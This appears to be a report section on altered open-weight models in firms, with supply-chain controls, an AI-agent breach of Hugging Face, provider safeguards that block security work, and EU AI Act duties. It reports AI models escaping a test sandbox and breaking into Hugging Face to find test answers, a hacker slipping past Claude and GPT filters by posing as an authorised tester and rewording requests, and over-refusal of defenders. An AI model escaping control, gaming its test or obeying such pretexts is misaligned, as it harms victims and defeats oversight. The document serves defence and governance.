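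何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, would like ways to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

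Neither side can measure what people do with the models, because the models run on private computers that the developers cannot monitor (WYSU, 2026). Garcia and colleagues looked instead at public software on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. They classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These findings neither support nor refute the claim that most use is legitimate, since both researchers and criminals may keep their software private.

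Much of the disagreement is about whether easy access adds anything when anyone can alter the weights. The GitHub data offer some support for Woodward. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the growth of a service that makes packaged models easy to install. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that convenience matters more than the number of models available.

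A business can accept the legitimate uses without settling this argument. If its security team needs a model without refusals, the business can approve one altered copy for that purpose, name the people who may use it and run it on a separate network. It then needs controls to stop everyone else from using that copy or installing another altered copy by accident.

### How an altered copy gets into a firm

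The simplest way for an altered model to enter a company is for a developer to download it. A search for an approved model on Hugging Face returns the official release among many derivatives with similar names. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Most were not made to remove refusals, but a busy developer may not check what a suffix in a file name means.

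Compressed versions are a more likely source of mistakes, because people have good reasons to want them. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Volunteers publish compressed versions because the developer may not offer the size a team needs. Some volunteers convert thousands of models with little regard for what is in them. Garcia and colleagues describe one account with more than 26,000 models, including altered ones.

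A contractor may also start from an altered copy. For example, a firm might hire a consultant to fine-tune a model on its legal documents, and the consultant might choose an altered model because it doesn't refuse to discuss crimes. The model does the job well, so the firm has no reason to ask about its refusals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been altered at least twice, so even a careful contractor may not know a model's whole history.

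Finally, a vendor's product can contain an altered model. About 16% of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found, or roughly 260, were document-processing systems, which businesses commonly install. Employees can also use altered models without downloading them. One commercial service sells access to explicitly uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4, so an employee could choose one from a menu, and a firm that checks only its own servers would miss it.

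### Labelled and hidden alterations

Most of the models in these counts are easy to recognise because their makers advertise the missing refusals to attract users. Blocking names and descriptions that contain words such as "uncensored" takes almost no effort and will catch many of them, but not all. On a test set of 2,436 models, Lin and colleagues found that keyword matching classified 74% correctly, compared with 99% for a method that also examined each model's parent models and training data.

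One example shows why ancestry helps. The model's description didn't mention missing safeguards, although its name was a hint. It did list a training dataset known to contain harmful material, and the model answered 93% of harmful requests. A specialist could have worked out what had happened from the information the maker provided, but an ordinary buyer would probably have missed it.

The clearest cases of deception involve malicious code, which can steal data as soon as someone loads the model. According to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*, thousands of people downloaded a model falsely attributed to the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Hidden code in the model searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. The scan that found this model also found fake accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. Hugging Face deleted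 the fake model and now scans uploads for malicious code.

Such scans are useful but can miss malicious code. heise's *Hugging Face* describes two models with malicious code that the site's scanners failed to flag, apparently because their maker had used an unusual form of compression. The models looked like a demonstration of the technique and not a real attack. Scans also don't show how a model will answer questions, which matters more to a firm worried about refusals. A model whose refusals have been removed has different numbers but contains no suspicious program for a scan to find. The software company Sonatype, in *AI Model Security*, makes a similar point about harmful training data.

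A secretly altered model that behaves normally is much harder to find than one labelled as altered, so the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that such models are rare. For most firms, an employee carelessly downloading a labelled copy is still the more likely problem.

### Checking a model before it runs

The first control is a list of approved sources. It should name particular accounts and models, because approving "Hugging Face" would admit all 3 million models. Hugging Face verifies the profiles of some large companies, which helps staff avoid impostors. The list works best if the firm keeps approved models on an internal server and blocks direct downloads from elsewhere, because otherwise staff can ignore it.

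The next step is to record each file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore proves that two files are identical, but not who made them or whether the model is safe. If the reference hash appears on the same page as the download, an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. After intruders broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. A firm that had already stored its own hashes could check this for the models it used.

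A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact file, but not that the signer was honest, that the key hadn't been stolen or that the model refuses anything. Someone who removes a model's refusals can sign the result with their own key and produce a valid signature, so the firm has to decide whose signatures it accepts. Many open-weight developers don't sign their models at all, so a firm may have to rely on hashes and its own records.

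*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate a Hugging Face service that automatically converts models to a safer file format. An attacker could have used this method to propose changes to any model whose owner trusted the service.

Hashes and signatures cover one file at a time, so the firm also needs a record of the model's history. It should list the starting model, what each person did to it, the data they used, and the hash before and after each change. Public descriptions are a poor substitute because the uploader writes them. Garcia and colleagues could not identify the original model behind 6% of the repositories they studied, and 21% of the original altered models had no information about how they had been altered. If the history has a gap, the firm should treat the model as one of unknown origin, even if the original developer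 is reputable.

Before the model goes into service, the firm should run its safety questions on it and compare the answers with those of the approved original. This is the only one of these controls that measures refusals directly. It easily catches crude alterations, but it can miss a backdoor or changes on subjects the questions don't cover. A changed answer doesn't prove tampering, because compression and legitimate fine-tuning can also change answers.

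Once the model has passed, the firm adds it to an inventory with its hash, owner, location, permitted use and filters. The inventory lets staff find every copy if a problem appears later. The firm can also use it to prevent problems by configuring its servers to load only model files whose hashes are listed.

### A compressed copy from an unknown account

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has approved an 8-billion-parameter model for drafting letters to customers. A team wants to run it on laptops, so a developer downloads a 4-gigabyte version from an unknown account. The page lists the approved model as the parent, but the uploader compressed a version that someone else had altered to remove its refusals, and did not say so.

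The approved model answered one of the 50 harmful requests in the insurer's test. This example assumes that the copy refuses 7.5% of such requests, the rate advertised for the altered GLM-5.3.

| Control | What happens | Does it catch the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved source list | The account is not on the list | Yes, if the firm blocks other downloads |
| Keyword rule | The name and description contain no warning words | No |
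| Malware scan | The file contains no malicious code | No |
| Hash from the uploader's page | The hashes match | No; this proves only that the download is intact |
| Hash of the approved model | The hashes differ | Only if the firm blocks every unlisted file, since an honest compressed copy would differ too |
| Signature | The uploader's signature is valid, or there is none | Only if the firm requires one from a signer it trusts |
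| Ancestry record | The page names the approved model as the parent | Only if someone checks the claim |
| Behavioural test | The copy answers about 46 of the 50 requests | Yes |
| Inventory | A later scan finds an unlisted model | Yes, but perhaps after months of use |

The hash comparison with the approved model is the easiest result to misread. The developer sees that the hashes don't match, remembers that compression changes every file, and carries on. Compression does explain the mismatch, but it would do so whether or not someone had also altered the model.

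The team could test the uploader's claim by compressing the approved weights with the same software and settings and comparing the hashes, which should match if the process gives the same output each time. But the team would then have its own compressed copy and no longer need the uploader's. The team should therefore get compressed versions from the original developer or make them in-house, which usually doesn't take long on one good workstation for a model this small. The insurer would then test the new copy and add its hash to the inventory.

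The insurer should have replaced the file even if the behavioural test had found nothing wrong. Fifty normal refusals would have shown that the obvious safeguards were present, but not who had made the copy.

### Models missing from the inventory

Nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of how many firms run models they have not recorded. The nearest evidence is a 293-day scan of the public internet by security researchers at SentinelLABS and the company Censys. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scan found 175,000 computers running open models that outsiders could reach. About 23,000 of these produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the computers had models set up to use tools, for example to run code or connect to other systems.

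The scan shows that many people expose self-hosted models to the internet, perhaps without meaning to. It doesn't establish how many firms do, because it counted computers, some of them in homes, and a firm may know about a model that outsiders can reach. The scan also could not detect models behind company firewalls, where most unrecorded ones probably are.

A firm can get a better answer by doing its own search. It can scan disks for large model files, look for model servers on its network, check its cloud bills for rented AI processors and ask vendors exactly which models their products use. Payments to outside AI services will reveal some of the models that employees use without downloading them. Employees are more likely to report what they have installed if the firm promises not to punish those who do.

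Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many models both missed. Suppose the disk scan finds 40 models and the network scan finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The network scan found 24 of the disk scan's 40 models, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the firm's models, the total is about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). Together the scans found 46, so both missed about four. The number missed is probably higher, because both scans would miss a model on a personal laptop that rarely connects to the office network.

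## The Hugging Face breach: when a provider's safeguards block legitimate work

Some organisations want a model with fewer refusals because a provider's safeguards have blocked their legitimate work. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 while it was looking into a break-in to its systems, and it finished the investigation with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Security specialists now cite the case as evidence that a safeguard the customer cannot adjust is a business risk. Providers can partly address this by relaxing the safeguards for customers they have vetted, but they can also withdraw that access.

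### The refused requests

The intruder was an AI agent. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 logged actions.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability without the filters that normally block such work. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The investigators, unlike the attacking models, soon encountered the full safeguards.

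Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. To find out what the intruder had done, it sent the log to leading models through commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware and incident-response analysis. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not name the models or say how many requests were blocked.

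The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but the company, in its own statement, credits it only with the analysis that followed.

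Self-hosting also kept the log data, including references to stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on managed models.

### Refusals as an operational risk

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, makes the broader argument. The "safety penalty" is the time that security staff lose when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. Most security teams cannot afford to build a leading model, so they rent one, and the provider decides what it will do. Each refusal returns an analyst to manual work, possibly during a live attack, while the attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks that the penalty used to be worth accepting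 because closed models were so much better, but that open-weight models have now made up most of the difference.

Cisco sells security products and Talos offers incident-response services, so both benefit when firms worry about this problem. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code mid-incident, but he runs a business built on open models. Some of Bianco's claims also go beyond the evidence. He says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention a delay. He calls the model unconstrained, but CAISI found that it refused most plainly malicious requests.

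A provider sets its filters with its most dangerous customers in mind, so the filters sometimes block legitimate customers by mistake. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin may well reduce the risk to the world, but it raises the risk that the filters will stop a security team's work.

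A provider can also change its filters without the customer doing anything. In late June Anthropic added a filter that blocks a newly reported way around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A customer that had measured refusals in early June would have had to measure them again in July.

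### How often safeguards block the wrong request

Reliable rates of wrongful refusal in security, medicine or law are hard to find. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not an error rate. It is also a poor guide to how often security teams are blocked, since most sessions have nothing to do with security. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the safeguards could trigger in every security session and the average could still be under 5%.

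Medical researchers had a clearer reason for concern. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 were routed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is less disruptive than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer and a notice that the model has changed. But a firm that chose Fable 5 for biology work would often have been using Opus 4.8 instead.

Filters also let malicious work through. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, telling the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got round those by rewording the requests. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about the user. Stricter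 filters alone therefore won't solve the problem, and a provider has good reason to check who its customers are.

A firm can measure wrongful refusals in its own work. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples collects 200 requests from past investigations involving phishing emails, malicious attachments and forged invoices. It removes personal data, sends the requests to the managed model, and records which ones the provider blocks or passes to a weaker model. If none are blocked, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If 12 are blocked and all 12 involve malicious attachments, the model may be useless for that task, even though it blocks only 6% of requests overall.

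Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can interrupt an automated investigation. If the provider wrongly blocks 1% of requests, and each block is independent of the others, an agent that makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. The insurer should check that its agent can skip a blocked request, log it for a person to review and continue.

### Fewer safeguards for vetted customers

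Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its version for vetted organisations, use the same underlying model. They differ mainly in their classifiers, the AI systems that filter requests and replies. Anthropic can relax these external safeguards for one customer without retraining the model or affecting anyone else.

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

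| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, running ransomware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
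| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Under this policy, Hugging Face's work would belong in the last row, so blocking it would be a mistake. But the log it had to submit contained material typical of the first row. A classifier that sees only the request may be unable to identify the sender as the victim.

Anthropic first offered Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. By June about 200 groups had access, in industries that included power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). An ordinary insurer would probably not have been among the first to get access.

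The Cyber Verification Program is open to more firms, because security professionals on any paid plan can apply. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of access, starting with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The current Mythos 5.2 is also available to vetted organisations through verification programmes for security and for biology research.

Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one successful applicant published, limits approval to a single organisation and the uses described in the application. A group with several subsidiaries might therefore have to apply several times. Anthropic continues to monitor the account and may narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity falls outside those terms.

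Customers also give up some confidentiality. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. It says it uses the data only for safety, does not train new models on it and logs all human access to it. An earlier version of the programme's rules, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, also required data retention for Opus and Sonnet, and customers with a zero-retention agreement had to set up a separate workspace. The insurer would have to decide whether logs containing policyholders' details may go into such a workspace.

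Members of OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model to verified defenders on 30 April. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although its data would have left the company.

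Vetting can be quick: AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But a firm that applies in the middle of a crisis can't count on the same speed. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the process to a bank's checks on its customers, in which unusual activity attracts scrutiny. This could be a problem for security teams, whose activity during an attack is bound to look unusual.

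### The suspension of June 2026

A customer can also lose access to a managed model through no fault of its own. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for every customer. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

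The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do the same.

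On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Vetted American customers therefore got their model back a few days before the general public, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the programme's other partners, including those overseas.

Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days, or about 5% of a year. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for less than nine hours a year. A firm whose software could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some quality, while one that had built its process around Fable 5's extra ability may have had to stop.

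Customers could hardly have predicted the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented. For years the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A senior export-control official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

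Moving to another American provider might not have helped a firm that needed the newest model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month, at the government's request. A self-hosted model would have kept running, but a law-abiding firm would have to stop using it if a government made it illegal.

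### Three ways to get fewer refusals

A firm that needs a less restricted model can apply for vetted access, run an open-weight model as released, or alter a model itself.

| | Vetted access to a managed model | Open-weight model as released | Model the firm alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The provider, for stated uses; the firm should also approve it internally | The firm | The firm |
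| Who monitors | The provider and the firm | The firm, and any hosting company | The firm, and any hosting company |
| What changes | The provider relaxes some external safeguards | Nothing in the weights; the firm chooses the filters | The model's trained refusals |
| Who can withdraw it | The provider or a government | The firm or its hosting company; a government could ban its use | The same |
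| How to undo it | The provider restores the usual safeguards | Switch the model off or add filters | Reload the original weights, then find and delete every altered copy |

Vetted access usually takes the least work, and the provider keeps watching for misuse by the firm's own staff. But vetted access does not protect the firm against an outage or a withdrawn approval, so it is a poor choice as the only tool for emergencies.

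Rob Lee, a former research chief at the security training company SANS and a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach, writes on its website that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". This advice suits Hugging Face, which has powerful computers and staff whose job is running open models, better than it suits most insurers. A mid-sized firm could instead keep an account with a hosting company, or test whether a smaller model that fits on its own hardware can read logs well enough. The hosting company may add its own filters, so the firm needs to run its 200 test requests there too.

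Outside evaluations, such as CAISI's of GLM-5.2, still apply if the insurer runs the model unaltered. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention altering the model before using it, which suggests that many security teams can get what they need without removing refusals. The insurer should consider alteration only if both other routes fail its tests, and someone outside the security team should then approve it, with an expiry date.

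Any model that reads an attacker's files needs protection from them. The files may contain hidden instructions, and in this breach they contained a lot of misleading material. Lee reports that the responders could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. The insurer should give the model a read-only copy of the logs on a separate network and have a person check its main conclusions against the original logs.

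The insurer also needs to decide in advance who may switch to the fallback, and make sure that person can be reached outside working hours. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the order to Anthropic arrived on a Friday evening.

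## The EU AI Act and contracts: who is responsible after a model is changed

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that changes a model, or the system around it, can take on legal duties that otherwise belong to the developer. Most business fine-tuning is too small to transfer these duties, even when it weakens the model's safeguards, so the firm has to rely on its contracts and its own tests.

### Providers and deployers

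The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act treats models and systems separately. A language model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

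One firm can have different roles for different tools. If the insurer from the earlier examples subscribes to a vendor's chat app, it is a deployer. If it builds a claims assistant around a downloaded model, it is the provider of that assistant, even if only its own staff use it and it never changes the weights. The model's developer is still the provider of the model.

The provider of a system has few duties under the Act unless the system is high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, so an insurer could easily own a high-risk system.

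In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The table combines the amended dates with those in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
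| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | Apply since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

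The new ban covers systems intended to make the prohibited images. It also covers systems that foreseeably can make them without significant technical modification and lack reasonable measures to prevent it. If the insurer's marketing team builds an image tool around an open-weight model and leaves out the filter, the insurer could break the law by putting that tool into service, even if nobody meant to misuse it. A firm that just uses someone else's system breaks this rule only if it uses the system to make the prohibited images.

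### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations).

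Because such changes are hard to judge, the guidelines use computing as an indicator. A change is expected to be significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that if a firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

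Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the weight should change. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the original training therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

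Now suppose the insurer tunes all the model's weights on 10 million tokens, enough for ten passes through 2,000 of its past replies to customers of about 500 tokens each. The tuning takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one 500,000th of the threshold. The experiments on ordinary business data showed that even tuning on this scale can weaken a model's refusals.

The next table compares the insurer's tuning with the other possible thresholds. The last row shows a lower threshold that the Commission's AI Office proposed for ordinary models in April 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

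| Threshold | Operations | Tokens the insurer would need | Multiple of the insurer's tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion | 790,000 |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | 7,900 |
| April 2025 proposal | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 710 |

A rough compute estimate is enough for the insurer. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, and the insurer would be below every threshold even if its estimate were 100 times too low. The guidelines don't specify whether several rounds of tuning count together, but the insurer would have to repeat this one 500,000 times to reach the main threshold.

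### The argument over compute

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a modification can substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without using much compute. Removing refusals is one example. A company that used a huge amount of compute to teach a model new languages could also cross the compute threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

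One reply is that compute is only an indicator, and the test is the change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that uses little compute could therefore still make someone a provider. Endal and colleagues cite work by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count fine-tuning, distillation and jailbreaking by altering a model's parameters as substantial changes. They usually wouldn't count adjusting settings, writing standing instructions or connecting a model to company documents.

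A company could probably remove all of an ordinary model's refusals without meeting either of the European Commission's tests for becoming its provider. The Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and doesn't mention dangerous changes that take little compute. The broader test, which covers changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, may also miss a loss of refusals. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more general or capable, since it already had the knowledge to answer. Its systemic risk may have risen, but the Act applies that term only to the most advanced models. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

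A second reply is that a low threshold would burden many companies whose modifications are harmless. The threshold proposed in April 2025 was about 700 times lower than the final one for the 70-billion-weight model, yet no publicly available model was known to have reached it. A threshold low enough to cover the insurer's tuning would therefore cover nearly every company that fine-tunes a large model.

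Becoming the provider would also do little for safety. A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary modified model mainly has to document its changes and new training data, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. These duties do not require it to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The insurer would learn more from running its release test before and after tuning than from preparing these documents.

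The objection is stronger for the most advanced models, whose providers must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If someone removed the refusals from such a model and published the result, the danger to the world could rise sharply, even though the change took almost no computing. It would make sense to judge that change by its effect and keep the compute threshold for ordinary business tuning.

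### Responsibility below the threshold

If the insurer's tuning doesn't make it a model provider, it is unclear who must keep the model's legal documentation up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make. There may be an exception if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider about its changes, so the original provider may not have the information it needs to update the documentation.

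Above the threshold, both companies may have duties, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

A firm that significantly changes a model may still avoid the model-provider duties if it uses the result only internally. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out three conditions: the model must not be essential to a product or service for others, affect people's rights or pose systemic risk. These conditions are hard to apply. An assistant that summarises internal meetings probably meets them, but one that summarises claims for staff may gradually become essential to the service policyholders receive.

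Endal and colleagues describe two ways to handle the uncertainty. A cautious firm documents every modification as if it were a provider. A more relaxed firm documents a modification this way only if it clearly alters the model's behaviour or risks, or crosses the threshold, and accepts that it may have to defend that judgement later. The cautious approach adds little work for the insurer, because it already keeps a record of each model's history.

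### Changing a high-risk system

Article 25 of the Act provides another way for a firm to become a provider, and this one has nothing to do with compute. From December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, a firm will become the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on an existing high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
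- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A firm can change a system's purpose without altering the model's weights. Schnurr gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although the model hasn't changed and someone else runs it. The insurer would therefore become a provider if it did the same, even with a managed model.

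The legal position is less clear if the insurer gives all its staff a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to summarise CVs, or even to compare candidates. The assistant then contributes to hiring, although nobody decided to build a recruitment system. The insurer should decide which of these uses to allow before they become routine.

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A change to a system that is already high-risk is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and the change either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. After a substantial change, the new provider must do another assessment, though by analogy with other EU product rules it need not repeat tests on parts that the change didn't affect.

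Schnurr proposes that official guidance list safeguard changes, such as reconfiguring filters, replacing guardrails and moving safety thresholds, among the changes that can affect compliance. The proposed list also includes fine-tuning, new tools and weaker human oversight. If the Commission accepts this, turning off one filter could have legal consequences even though it uses no training compute. But this is one researcher's proposal, and it covers only high-risk systems.

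Schnurr also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the research series, and all three would benefit from a narrow reading. Still, the concern is reasonable, because firms might put off useful repairs if every update required a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that the authorities consider periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. The absolute limit in the insurer's release test serves the same purpose.

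A firm can reduce the burden by planning ahead. If a system keeps learning, the Act allows its first assessment to cover changes the provider has defined in advance. A provider that expects to retrain every quarter could specify the kind of data it will use and the test results the system must achieve each time. A version that didn't meet those specifications would fall outside the plan.

For most private firms, the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already in use before the December 2027 deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the insurer introduces a recruitment tool in October 2027 and replaces its model a year later, it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements at once. It should find out whether it would before signing the contract for the new model.

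### What the original supplier owes

When a firm becomes the provider of an AI system under Article 25, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. The European Union's July amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers that fail to cooperate can face fines.

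A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform serves banks and insurers, excludes high-risk uses, according to Endal and colleagues. A customer that ignored such an exclusion and used a platform to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, lose its right to the supplier's help and break its contract.

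The Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose models. A firm that downloads a model from a public website may have nobody to sign such an agreement with. Before building a high-risk system on open weights, the insurer should ask whether the developer, or a company that hosts the model, will sign one.

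Open-weight developers may also owe less documentation. If a model has a genuinely free and open-source licence, earns its developer no money and poses no systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to give technical information to firms that build on the model, but must still publish a summary of the training data. A firm that hosts such a model may therefore have the least official information about it despite having the most control over it.

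### Licences that limit changes

Open-weight licences often contain terms written for a single model. Cooley lists limits on commercial use, acceptable purposes and volume, and rules on branding. Some licences forbid using the model or its outputs to improve a competing model. Others require a firm that distributes a derivative to offer it on the same open terms, which could be a serious problem if the firm regards its tuned version as a trade secret.

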